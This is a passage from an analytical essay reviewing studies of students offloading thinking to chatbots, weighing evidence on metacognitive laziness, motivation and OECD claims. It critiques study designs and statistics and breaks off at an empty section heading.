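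A driver who follows a satnav to a wedding only wants to get there, not to learn the route, but relying on satnavs may still weaken spatial memory. Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) in which habitual satnav users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. This is a correlation, and people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use a satnav. The follow-up also covered only 13 drivers. The problem is much clearer for a trainee taxi driver, who needs to learn to find the way.

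Spell-checking seems harmless in a history essay, which is marked on its argument, but less so for a child learning to spell or an adult learning French. The tool's design also matters, because software that underlines a mistake leaves the writer to fix it, whereas autocorrect may fix it before the writer notices.

A chatbot's summary of a set text is the hardest case. Poquet and colleagues use a 1978 model of reading in which Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk proposed that readers grasp a whole text by dropping details, generalising from what is left and constructing statements that the text never makes outright. Summarising involves much the same steps, so a student who reads only the chatbot's summary has skipped most of the work of comprehension, however accurate the summary may be. But a student reading in a second language may be working so hard on each sentence that they lose the overall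 argument, and a summary might make the original readable for them. A third student might write a summary first and then compare it with the chatbot's.

Whether offloading harms learning depends on what the student is supposed to be learning and already knows, not just on the tool. This makes school policies harder to write.

### Less effort and weaker arguments

In *Cognitive Ease at a Cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen, using either ChatGPT or Google, and make a recommendation. The students who used ChatGPT reported a lower mental load but gave weaker arguments for their recommendations.

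If ChatGPT had removed only extraneous load, such as clicking through irrelevant pages, the students' arguments should have been at least as good. Comparing sources that disagree is tiresome, but it is how people find out what there is to argue about. The result fits the idea that students offloaded some useful effort along with the useless. It does not show that they learned less, because the arguments were part of the task. It also fits poorly with the OECD's first premise, since the students with the chatbot produced worse work.

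Mittal and colleagues ran a similar but longer comparison. They asked people recruited online to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, with either ChatGPT or Google Search. Those using Google had to switch off its AI summaries. On a knowledge test at the end, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points and the Google group 12.9.

The evidence for the abstract's claim that ChatGPT led to a worse outcome is weak. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished the experiment, so the groups that took the test were no longer the randomly assigned ones. The gap corresponds to an effect size of about 0.55 in Google's favour, but with so few people the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to more than 1. The reported p value of 0.069 is for a one-sided test, which considers a difference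 in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14.

Mittal and colleagues also compared the groups on each of the nine multiple-choice questions and found a difference on two. When asked to interpret a nutrition label, 57% of the ChatGPT group answered correctly, against 95% of the Google group. On a question comparing animal and plant proteins, the figures were 21% and 57%. Neither difference is statistically significant after a standard correction for running nine tests. The differences may also reflect the material ChatGPT provided rather than offloading, since participants complained that it had not shown them any real nutrition labels and that it assumed everyone ate meat.

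The participants' diaries are more informative. ChatGPT users mentioned browsing without a specific question in 9% of their entries, and Google users in 44%. Nearly half of the ChatGPT entries described getting a finished product, such as a meal plan or a grocery list, compared with 6% of the Google entries. One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each macronutrient a balanced meal should contain, and it gave them a meal plan and offered a grocery list. A Google user with a similar question read on a dietitian's blog that carbohydrates should supply 45% to 65% of calories.

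This complicates Risko and Gilbert's account, in which a person weighs up a task and decides to delegate it. The participant had asked for a principle and had not decided to delegate the meal planning, but ChatGPT did it anyway. The participant intended to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the experiment.

### The essay study with brain recordings

A study from the MIT Media Lab made offloading a subject for newspapers. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 participants into three groups of 18 and had them write 20-minute essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Each group kept the same method for three sessions. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). In a fourth session, 18 participants switched, so that those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had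 used no tool wrote with ChatGPT. The study took four months.

Kosmyna and colleagues reported that connectivity, the statistical coupling between signals at different electrodes, was weakest in the ChatGPT group. These participants also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Some of the differences persisted after the switch. The researchers called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

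The OECD reports that only 12% of the ChatGPT group could quote something from their essay within an hour of writing it, compared with 89% of the other two groups. That 12% is impossible in a group of 18, where two people are 11% and three are 17%. In the paper, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users (83%) could not quote accurately, which leaves at most 17% who could. The 89% figure is correct (16 of 18). The error makes little difference, but the OECD also omits that the figures come from the first session. In later sessions, participants had reason to expect the question.

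The OECD's account of the fourth session has a more serious problem. It says that people who moved from ChatGPT to writing alone had low recall, while those who moved the other way kept theirs. This matches the paper's discussion section, but *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) found that the results section reports the opposite, with better quoting scores for the people who moved from ChatGPT to writing alone. Only about nine people switched in each direction, so the result would be fragile even if the paper were consistent.

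Stanković and colleagues calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. At the more usual 80%, the same calculation gives roughly 100, still nearly twice the number Kosmyna and colleagues had. Some comparisons between essay topics involved only two to four essays per group.

Their criticisms of the brain data are harder to answer. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance on pairs of electrodes. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false positives if the tools made no difference. Kosmyna's team corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not establish that it had done so consistently. A connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections does not measure how hard anyone's brain was working.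 By the same count, the ChatGPT group had more connections than the unaided group in one frequency band. Lower connectivity could also reflect lower motivation or a shift in attention.

Quoting a sentence may also be a poor measure of learning, because a student can understand an argument without remembering how it was worded. The interviewers asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better measure, but Stanković and colleagues found no results for that question in the paper. It is therefore unclear why the OECD says that the ChatGPT group was less able to summarise its essays' viewpoint.

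Other critics objected to the interpretation or the setting. In *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* (2026), the media scholar Raquel Evangelista argues that the study has problems in its assumptions about knowledge as well as in its technique. The educational psychologist Guido Makransky found the paper interesting but said that students outside the laboratory would, and should, use AI differently (Jones, *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, 2025). In an FAQ for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers themselves asked journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" or "harm".

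The finding that holds up best is that people who let ChatGPT supply their sentences under time pressure could not repeat those sentences afterwards. This is not very surprising, because they had not composed them. Participants who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tool. Stanković and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that cognitive debt rises with the amount a person delegates. The kind of work delegated may matter instead, since the search engine supplied information but left the writing to the participants.

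### How much students offload, and what

Poquet and colleagues tried to separate those two things. They gave 97 university students in Germany two texts with opposing views on predictive modelling in education and asked them to write an essay combining the two. The students could use a general-purpose chatbot in the same window, but 12 did not. The researchers classified all 564 prompts as active or passive, depending on whether the student was directing the work, and as local or global, depending on whether the prompt concerned a detail or the whole text. For example, "Write me a 300-word synthesis" was passive and global, while "What does the assumption mean in text A?" was active and local.

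Grouping the students by these proportions produced four patterns of chatbot use, besides the students who did not use it:

| Pattern | Students | Average prompts | Active prompts | Essay in student's own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying words and concepts | 17 | 2.9 | 81% | 91% |
| Handing over the whole task | 41 | 5.5 | 4% | 61% |
| Handing over comprehension | 15 | 8.9 | 12% | 58% |
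| Directing structure and text | 12 | 12.9 | 36% | 24% |

Counting prompts would have been misleading. The 12 heaviest users were more involved in steering the work than the 41 who handed over the whole task, and a teacher's six-prompt limit would barely have affected the larger group. But the heaviest users also wrote the least themselves, and nearly two-thirds of their prompts were passive, so Poquet and colleagues' label for them, "strategic", seems too favorable.

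The students' ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly between the patterns. The seven who prompted most, about 25 times each, gave the highest average rating. Seven people are too few to establish anything, but sending a chatbot two messages a minute may itself be tiring. Although Stadler and colleagues found a lower load, offloading may not always feel like less work.

Poquet and colleagues found that students offload very different things with the same tool on the same assignment. They did not test what the students learned, so their experiment doesn't show which of these patterns, if any, harm learning.

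### Surveys and usage records

Two widely cited papers from 2025 link AI use to weaker critical thinking, and both rely on correlations. Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially the youngest, and that offloading statistically accounted for part of the link.

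The survey behind that last result was taken at one moment, so it cannot establish what came first or confirm a mechanism. People who dislike effortful thinking may both offload more and score lower. For the workers in Lee and colleagues' study, checking less when a tool seemed reliable could have been sensible, depending on whether the tool deserved their confidence and whether they still needed practice at the task.

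Usage records are a better source because they show what students did over time. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing whether they had retained the material. Comparing problems by how easily AI can answer them helps rule out a general decline in effort, but the analysis was not an experiment, and much else changed in schools after 2022.

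### The calculator precedent

People have worried about offloading since at least Plato, who condemned writing for weakening memory, though few people now think literacy was a mistake. The best evidence from schools is about calculators. Margondai and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses, one of 79 studies (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) and one of 54 (Ellington, 2003), as finding that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which technology users had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weaker evidence about chatbots in schools, because healthier people may find it easier to keep using technology, and because older adults, unlike students, are not learning to write essays.

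The calculator findings are a serious objection to any claim that handing over mental work must weaken the mind, but they come with conditions. Ellington found improvements when students had calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, though there was still no sign of harm. Hembree and Dessart's results were favourable, except that sustained calculator use in fourth grade seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Children in that grade are about nine or ten, and arithmetic is still a large part of what they are learning.

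Most of these students also had a teacher who decided when they could use calculators, whereas a student at home with a chatbot usually has no such supervision. The calculator evidence may therefore apply more to planned use in class, which the OECD supports, than to the unsupervised use it warns against.

The larger difference is that a chatbot can take over understanding the problem as well as doing the arithmetic. Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 200, and a pupil has to find out how many are left. To use a calculator, the pupil must first see that the problem calls for 14 × 24 − 200. With a chatbot, the pupil can paste in the question and get the answer, 136, with an explanation that the pupil is free to ignore.

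Margondai and colleagues similarly distinguish offloading storage or calculation from offloading "the composition of thought". They consider this difference a good reason to think chatbots might break with the historical pattern, but describe the idea as a hypothesis with limited early support. To test it, they want studies that follow people over time and separate those who use AI to store information from those who use it to compose.

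## Metacognitive laziness: no longer checking one's own thinking

A student who has a chatbot average ten laboratory readings has offloaded the arithmetic. If the readings all lie between 12 and 19 and the chatbot returns 47, the student may still notice the mistake, since an average can't be larger than every number in the list. Another student pastes in the 47 without looking, or asks the chatbot whether it is right and accepts the answer. That student has offloaded the checking as well as the arithmetic, and the OECD's third premise is partly about offloading the checking.

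Fan, Tang and colleagues coined the term in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), which the *British Journal of Educational Technology* published in 2025. They define it as learners depending on AI, handing over the regulation of their own thinking, and "less effectively associating responsible metacognitive processes with learning tasks". In other words, learners become worse at applying planning and checking to the task. A student might polish a paragraph five times without checking it against the question.

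The idea of metacognitive laziness draws on research into self-regulated learning, in which students set goals, choose strategies and check their own progress. The psychologist Barry Zimmerman divided this process into planning before a task, monitoring during it and reflection afterwards. A chatbot can take over any of these steps. A student can ask it for an outline, whether a draft is finished, or what mark to expect. The sociologist Mark Carrigan sees the danger in the passivity that spreads from this reliance. In *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, Carrigan (2026) calls the concept useful but is sceptical of the experiment behind it.

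Metacognitive laziness is different from laziness as a character trait. A lazy student may even be good at metacognition, since knowing exactly which topics to skip and what mark to expect takes a good deal of self-monitoring.

Researchers have since blurred this distinction. AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a six-item Metacognitive Laziness Scale, which a team from Hong Kong and Australia built by rewording a questionnaire about avoiding work. In one item, students rate whether they use AI for assignments "so I don't have to think too hard". Students who agree are reporting a motive close to everyday laziness, but they may or may not check the result. Among 144 undergraduates in health-related subjects, those with higher scores were more disaffected with learning. The survey could not show whether AI use had weakened their self-regulation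 or whether students who already avoided effort used AI in this way.

Fan and colleagues also suggested why people using a chatbot might stop checking their own thinking. They cited experiments from 2007 by Adam Alter and others, in which people reasoned more carefully when a task felt difficult, and suggested that fluent AI answers remove that feeling of difficulty. The experiments are shaky support for this idea. In the best-known one, people solved more trick questions when the questions were in a hard-to-read font, but in 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

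### Four ways to revise an essay

Fan and colleagues ran their experiment in a laboratory between July and September 2023, with 117 university students whose average age was about 23. All of them were writing in English as a second language. They had two hours to read about artificial intelligence, differentiated teaching (adapting lessons to different students) and scaffolding (support that a teacher withdraws as the learner improves), and to write 200 to 400 words on education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise. Everybody worked under the same conditions until the revision, when the researchers split them at random into four groups:

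- The control group revised alone, with the marking criteria and the same basic tools as before.
- The ChatGPT group could question GPT-4 in a chat window. It already had the readings, the marking criteria and the student's essay.
- The human-expert group could chat live with an experienced teacher of academic writing, who could also see the essay.
- The checklist group could press a button for feedback on grammar, academic style, originality and how well the essay combined its topics.

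The checklist tools also used generative AI. GPT-4 supplied the comments on spelling and grammar, and a GPT-based classifier sorted the content. Two of the kinds of help the experiment compared therefore involved a language model, so describing it as AI versus no AI would be too simple.

The researchers restricted the ChatGPT group's chatbot to the task and configured it to give advice without writing the essay. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal call this chatbot general-purpose in the OECD's overview, although it fits the overview's own description of an educational tool. If the students in this experiment were metacognitively lazy, standing instructions to the chatbot did not prevent it. Despite the restrictions, the researchers also saw some students copy ChatGPT's example sentences into their essays.

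### Reading self-regulation from clicks

Fan and colleagues could not directly observe students checking their ideas, so they inferred it from page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes. Software turned these into actions, such as opening the marking criteria or editing the essay, and then sorted sequences of actions into processes. Reading the instructions counted as orientation, using the planner as planning, and looking at the timer as monitoring. Going from the essay to the instructions and back counted as evaluation.

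The software recorded an evaluation when a student in the checklist group went from the essay to the checklist, but it recorded "Other" when a student asked ChatGPT or the teacher whether the argument made sense. The checklist group showed significantly more evaluation than the control group, while the ChatGPT and human-expert groups did not. Some of that difference resulted from the coding rules. The logs also didn't capture students' thinking, so a student who weighed up ChatGPT's advice for a minute and one who daydreamed could leave the same trace.

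Compared with the control group, the students with ChatGPT spent more of their activity on writing and reorganising and less on reading the source texts. They showed more orientation and did not differ in monitoring or planning. The counts therefore provide little evidence that students with ChatGPT regulated their own learning less than students working alone.

The case for metacognitive laziness rests mostly on the order of events. The researchers estimated how likely each process was to follow another:

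$$P(i \to j) = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

Here *n* with subscripts *i* and *j* is the number of times students went straight from process *i* to process *j*, and the denominator is the total number of moves they made out of *i*. If students left their writing 100 times and went to ChatGPT 40 of those times, the probability is 0.4. Fan and colleagues mapped these probabilities for each group and highlighted differences of more than 10 percentage points.

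The ChatGPT group moved back and forth between the chatbot, their writing and evaluation. The control group connected their revising with the readings and the instructions more often than the ChatGPT group did. The human-expert group also connected revising with the readings more often, and moved more between orientation and evaluation. One difference favoured the ChatGPT group, who were more likely than either of these groups to go from planning to reading.

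The comparison with the control group is biased because the probabilities of moving from one process to each of the others must add up to 1, so adding the chatbot as an option makes the other connections look weaker. Suppose a student working alone goes from the essay to the readings 20 times and to the instructions 20 times, so each has a probability of 0.5. A student with ChatGPT does the same but also goes from the essay to the chatbot 20 times. Each probability is then one third, even though this student went back to the instructions just as often.

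The human-expert group is a fairer comparison, since its members also had help. Talking to a teacher seems to have led students to return to the texts and the criteria. But a gap above 10 points, the threshold for highlighting, could still have arisen by chance, and the groups had only 35 and 25 members.

### Better revisions, equal learning

The students answered ten test questions on AI in education before and after the task, and another ten on AI in healthcare to measure transfer. They also filled in a questionnaire on motivation. The table shows group averages, with interest scored out of 5.

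| Group | First draft (of 25) | Revised essay | Gain | Rise in knowledge score | Transfer score | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support (27) | 14.7 | 16.3 | 1.6 | 20 points | 79% | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT (35) | 13.5 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 19 points | 78% | 3.5 |
| Human expert (25) | 14.9 | 16.4 | 1.5 | 14 points | 77% | 3.6 |
| Checklist tools (30) | 14.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 16 points | 78% | 3.6 |

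Fan and colleagues reverse the table's control and checklist group sizes in their description of the sample. They also repeat the checklist group's first-draft score where its revised score should be, so the table's 15.8 is the first-draft score plus the average gain.

Students with ChatGPT improved their essays significantly more than any other group. They improved by 2 points more than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.9. They had also started with the lowest scores, though not significantly so, which left them more room to improve. Their finished essays scored only 0.8 points higher than the control group's, a gap that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

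The groups did not differ significantly in knowledge, transfer or any of the four aspects of motivation that the questionnaire measured. But the students had done most of their reading before any of them received support, so any harm from the final hour would have been hard to detect with the tests. They also did not revise another essay alone, which would have tested the skill that ChatGPT was most likely to have taken over.

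Fan and colleagues nevertheless treat the nearly equal transfer scores as support for the view that learners do better when they regulate their own learning. The scores would support that view if the students who worked alone had clearly outscored those who used ChatGPT, but the averages were 78.5% and 78.2%.

The data show that students with ChatGPT organised their revision around it, improved their drafts more and learned about as much as everyone else. Calling this metacognitive laziness implies that they also depended on the chatbot and had stopped regulating themselves. Fan and colleagues wrote only of "potential" metacognitive laziness, and listed the lack of a purpose-built measure of it among the study's limitations. Their introduction describes it as a habit of avoiding effort, and a single hour with a chatbot is too short to show that students have such a habit.

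Later accounts were less cautious. According to the OECD's overview, the ChatGPT group did fewer metacognitive tasks, "especially evaluation and orientation", but in the experiment they did more orientation than the control group. In the book's second chapter, Gašević and Yan wrote that these students were less likely to monitor themselves, but the logs showed no difference in monitoring between the two groups. Yan and colleagues attributed metacognitive laziness to "frequent use" of generative AI, but the experiment did not compare frequent with infrequent use. They also cited the experiment when arguing that delegating metacognition can stunt motivation, but it found no such effect. Gašević co-wrote the chapter, Yan and colleagues' article and the paper reporting the experiment.

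### Asking a teacher and asking ChatGPT

Gašević and Yan credit the term "metacognitive laziness" to Fan and colleagues. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal, who equate it with cognitive offloading, attribute it to a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues on how students seek help.

Chen and colleagues compared students who revised their essays with a human expert and students who used a chatbot. The comparison resembles the earlier one because both papers grew out of one project. In the webinar slides *Learning and Regulating with ChatGPT*, Fan (2024) presents the help-seeking analysis as a closer look at the ChatGPT and human-expert groups, based on screen recordings. Chen and colleagues' work therefore shouldn't count as a separate confirmation, although it appears in the overview as "another study".

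The analysis used psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall's 1981 model of help-seeking. Students with a human expert followed the steps that such models predict. A student works out what is wrong, perhaps that the conclusion doesn't follow from the second paragraph, and asks the expert about it. The student then judges whether the suggestion would fix the problem, asks again if it wouldn't, and only then changes the essay. Some students with a chatbot asked for help straight away and put the answer into the essay. According to the OECD, they often skipped the diagnosis, the evaluation and the repeated asking.

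Research on help-seeking distinguishes instrumental help, which gives learners just enough to carry on, from executive help, which does the task for them. "How do I make my essay more formal?" is a request for instrumental help, and "Make my essay more formal" for executive help. Fan was concerned that students who sought executive help from ChatGPT were not evaluating or monitoring its responses.

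Skipping one's own diagnosis of the essay is easier to defend. Students have good reason to bring a busy teacher a precise question, because a vague one wastes the teacher's time and may be embarrassing to ask. One student in the human-expert group hoped that the teacher would "never get tired and judgmental about my questions". Students don't need to impress a chatbot, and ChatGPT already had the essay and the marking criteria, so asking it what was wrong was a quick way to get a diagnosis.

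*Asking generative artificial intelligence the right questions* (2025) interprets a similar comparison favourably, suggesting that learners may be less hesitant to admit gaps in their knowledge to generative AI than to a human tutor, and more willing to repair them. Admitting a gap is a form of metacognition. Fan, too, concluded that older, linear models may not adequately explain how people work with AI. If so, departure from such a model would be a poor test of laziness.

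Failing to evaluate ChatGPT's suggestions is harder to excuse, because the researchers had warned the ChatGPT group that its feedback might be inaccurate and that they needed to use their own judgement. Even if asking for help was sensible, a student who pastes in a suggestion without judging it cannot tell good advice from bad.

### Economy, low stakes and design

Checking less can be sensible. People don't recount the change from a machine that has never short-changed them, and a student who wants a better essay by the end of the hour may be right to consult a tool that has the marking criteria. In the experiment, this saved effort with no measurable loss of learning.

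But to save effort sensibly, a student must judge correctly when checking is unnecessary, and that judgement is metacognitive. Chatbots may distort it. In a 2024 experiment by Urban and colleagues, cited by Fan and colleagues, students found problems easier with ChatGPT, and those who thought it more useful judged their own work less accurately. The Turkish students who had practised with the standard chatbot also failed to notice how little they had learned.

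The setting was artificial, too. These students wrote one short essay in a laboratory, with little at stake, and may not have cared enough to check ChatGPT's advice. Random assignment partly answers this objection, because the stakes were equally low in every group. But it can't show whether students would check more carefully, or copy more, if the essay were graded. In the Turkish trial, practice counted towards final grades and many students still asked for the answer, so higher stakes don't reliably solve the problem.

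Another criticism is that the word "laziness" blames students for how companies design chatbots. A chatbot that produces a finished answer in seconds, without indicating uncertainty or asking anything back, gives students little reason to reflect, and the same students might look diligent with another tool.

There is some evidence for metacognitive laziness. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) compared how high-school students behaved when an AI acted as a tutor, a collaborator or a solver. Students did the least independent work before turning to the AI when it was a solver. They also did the most processing of their own with the tutor and the least with the solver. However, they showed the most signs of stress with the tutor.

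The experiment by Fan and colleagues points the same way. According to Fan's slides, the checklist tools improved students' ability to assess their own work, and these students did so better than the other three groups. That result does not depend on how the logs classified clicks. As a drawback, Fan reported that students given a tool tended to credit it for how their writing turned out and reflected less on their own abilities.

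Fan and colleagues define metacognitive laziness in terms of how a person and a tool interact, and they called for support to help students divide the work well. But a teacher who hears that a pupil is "metacognitively lazy" will probably think about the pupil rather than the interaction. A term such as "delegated monitoring" would describe the behaviour without accusing the pupil.

### Showing people what they hand over

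If the behaviour depends on design, changing the design should reduce it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in the United Kingdom, with an average age of 39. Participants practised ten fraction arithmetic problems and then solved six new ones without help. One group practised without AI. The others had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only when explicitly asked.

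Some participants with the assistant also received metacognitive feedback after each practice problem. This feedback, generated by a language model, described how the person had just used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding next time. It did not tell them to ask for less help. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. One group received both the feedback and these graded points, and one received neither.

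Feedback reduced requests for complete answers from about one in six practice problems to about one in nine. It worked mainly by interrupting runs of requests. After asking for one answer, participants asked for the next in 69.7% of cases without feedback and 55.9% with it. In the unaided test, participants who had received feedback got about 65% of the problems right, compared with 60% for the other participants who had used AI.

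The evidence for these two main effects is modest. Maier and colleagues had predicted the direction of both in advance and used one-sided tests, which gave p values of 0.026 for requests and 0.030 for test scores. Two-sided tests would double both values, putting them just above the usual 5% threshold. The analysis of runs was exploratory.

About 38% of participants with feedback alone asked for at least one complete answer, compared with 39% of those with the assistant and no intervention. Feedback did not make people significantly better at predicting their test scores or at telling their correct answers from their mistakes. It also did not clearly raise scores above those of the group that had practised without AI, which also scored 65%. That group did not score significantly higher than those with the plain assistant either, so there was no clear harm from AI for the feedback to undo.

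The graded points made people use the assistant less overall, but didn't significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. The points apparently didn't teach people which kinds of help to avoid.

The experiment also provides mixed evidence on whether people are to blame for relying on AI. They varied widely in how often they asked it for answers. People who enjoyed effortful thinking asked less, which suggests that something like a trait matters. But those who doubted they could do the problems without AI asked more, and a teacher could easily mistake their lack of confidence for laziness.

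Maier and colleagues changed what people did but did not measurably change how well they judged themselves. The feedback may have worked as a reminder, or as a mild embarrassment, more than as training in self-monitoring. A language model also did part of the monitoring by detecting the pattern of requests and pointing it out. Since the feedback continued throughout the practice, the experiment can't show whether people would start monitoring themselves once it stopped.

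## Motivation and engagement

The OECD warned of "disengagement" as well as metacognitive laziness. The two may differ, since students who stop checking their work may still care about the subject. Disengagement could mean that students stop wanting to learn, put less thought into their work, or enjoy it less and give up sooner.

### Wanting to learn, thinking and keeping going

Motivation is the wish to learn something. Psychologists call it intrinsic when it comes from interest in the activity and extrinsic when it comes from something outside the activity, such as marks. Cognitive engagement is how much thought a student puts into a task. Enjoyment is how much the student likes the task, and persistence is how long the student keeps working on it.

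Suppose Marta is learning Spanish because she wants to work in Madrid. She used to write a paragraph each evening with a dictionary, but she found it tedious and usually gave up after twenty minutes. Now she tells a chatbot about her day in English, and it turns her account into a funny Spanish diary. She looks forward to this and spends an hour on it. She wants to learn Spanish as much as before, but she does far less thinking in Spanish. Her teacher would judge the chatbot a success from a questionnaire about enjoyment, but a serious failure from a count of the sentences Marta had put together herself.

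Most of the OECD's evidence is about thinking, such as Stadler and colleagues' ratings of mental load and Kosmyna and colleagues' brain recordings. The studies in the OECD overview that measured motivation did not find a loss. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups. Motivation was higher among students who used an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course and among those who used an AI reading tool in China. The Harvard and Chinese tools were educational, so these results don't contradict a warning about general-purpose chatbots, but they don't support it either.

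There is also a theoretical argument, which Yan and colleagues base on self-determination theory. In this theory, intrinsic motivation depends on people feeling in control of what they do. A student who hands over the planning and evaluating has a smaller part in the work and may lose interest in it. *Generative AI an academic equalizer*, a paper on university students, uses the same theory to argue the opposite. Under the theory, people also need to feel competent, and quick help can make students feel more capable of success. Both arguments are plausible, so the theory alone isn't enough to predict which effect will be larger.

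### Why students say they use AI

The Estonian students' main reasons for using AI were to get better scores, make tasks easier and save time. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal comment that "these uses typically do not support student learning", but these are reasons for using AI, and they don't show how students used it. A student who wants a better score might ask for the answer or for an explanation. Students commonly used AI to answer homework questions and generate ideas. Younger students more often mentioned checking facts, and older ones summarised topics and made visuals for presentations.

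In the seven-country European survey, 31% of students used AI to get complete solutions, 29% for interactive material that guided them through a topic, and 20% to plan or track their learning. Students could choose several answers, so some of those who got complete solutions may also have used AI to plan.

German university students reported similar use. About a third regularly used AI as a learning partner, for instance to discuss course content, and about 22% used it at least once a week to generate text. But 78% had never used it as a learning system that gave them feedback on their progress.

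Students may be reluctant to admit to shortcuts, so records of what they typed are a useful check on what they say. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed undergraduates' conversations with the chatbot. They found five main kinds of use, including generating content but also seeking information and thinking about their own learning.

Social pressure can also lead students to use AI tools. *Many students in China are choosing to learn AI* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on a study of nearly 1,500 university students in China, whose most common motive for using the tools in class was fear of the shame of not fitting in or not meeting expectations. Because of this pressure, their use of the tools is weak evidence of how interested they were in their courses.

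Students' reports that AI saves them time do not show that it made them less motivated. A student may save time on one subject to spend it on another. Students also wanted to finish homework quickly long before ChatGPT was released in 2022, and copied from friends to do it. To show that chatbots reduced motivation, researchers would need to know how motivated the same students were beforehand, or compare them with similar students who had no chatbot.

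### Following students over time

In a study cited by the OECD, Abbas and colleagues (2024) surveyed 494 university students in three rounds, one to two weeks apart. They asked about workload and time pressure, then about ChatGPT use, and finally about procrastination, memory and grades. Students with heavier workloads and more time pressure used ChatGPT somewhat more. Those who used it more also procrastinated more, reported more trouble remembering things and had slightly lower grades.

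The link with procrastination was moderate. Students one standard deviation above average in ChatGPT use were about 0.31 standard deviations above average in procrastination, but only 0.10 below average in grades. Students who worried more about their grades used ChatGPT slightly less, if anything, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that students use it mainly to raise their scores.

Spacing out the questions makes it less likely that a passing mood affected all the answers, but it doesn't establish what caused what. Abbas and colleagues measured procrastination only once, at the end, so they could not tell whether it had changed. As PsyPost's *ChatGPT linked to declining academic performance and memory loss in new study* notes, procrastinators may be more inclined to use ChatGPT. Starting an essay late leaves less time to write it, which is an obvious reason to use the tool. The grades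 are even harder to interpret because students reported their cumulative average, which covers their whole degree so far, and some of that work may have come before they ever used ChatGPT.

The OECD chapter says that the use of ChatGPT "came at a cost" and led to "unintended negative consequences". The finding about workload suggests a different reading, in which too much work leads students to procrastinate, get lower grades and turn to ChatGPT. If so, the main problem is workload, and taking away the chatbot would not fix it.

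In the second study, Xie and colleagues (2024) followed learners for a year, tracking how often they used chatbots and how autonomous they were in their learning. Among people who used chatbots purely to acquire knowledge, those who used them more often were less autonomous. For people who wanted companionship, social presence (the feeling that somebody is there) had a positive effect on autonomy.

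A year, unlike a laboratory session, is long enough to see habits form. But the learners chose how often to use a chatbot and why. Those who found it hard to study alone may have asked it more questions, and would then have scored lower on autonomy regardless of the chatbot's effect. Autonomy also differs from motivation, because a student may be keen to learn and still depend on help. Even so, the direction of the result differed between two groups of users, so it is risky to assume that chatbots have a single effect on engagement.

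### Findings that motivation rises

Many papers report that AI makes students more motivated. *Generative AI an academic equalizer* cites reviews and meta-analyses that found motivational benefits for university students, and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching did better than conventional teaching. *The motivational impact of GenAI tools in language learning (2025)*, a quasi-experiment (a comparison of groups that were not randomly assigned), concluded that teachers can raise motivation by using the tools strategically.

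*Not Just Answers (2026)* compared one group of college students in 2023 with another in 2025 and found higher intrinsic and extrinsic motivation in the later group. One might have expected the reverse if chatbots had been steadily reducing students' motivation. But these were different students, and by 2025 many more people had learned to use ChatGPT for something other than quick answers.

A common weakness of this research is that "motivation" may include enthusiasm for the tool. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity*, a study from China, openly combines interest in AI technology with interest in completing learning tasks. It argues that AI makes tasks easier, which can make students more interested in learning. That could be true of a student who was close to giving up. But Marta's easier task no longer gives her practice in writing Spanish, so her motivation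 score on such a questionnaire could rise while she learned less.

These results are still evidence against a general claim that AI makes students lose interest. They are weaker evidence against the OECD's narrower warning, because a teacher who plans how a class will use AI is doing what the OECD recommends.

### Taking the AI away

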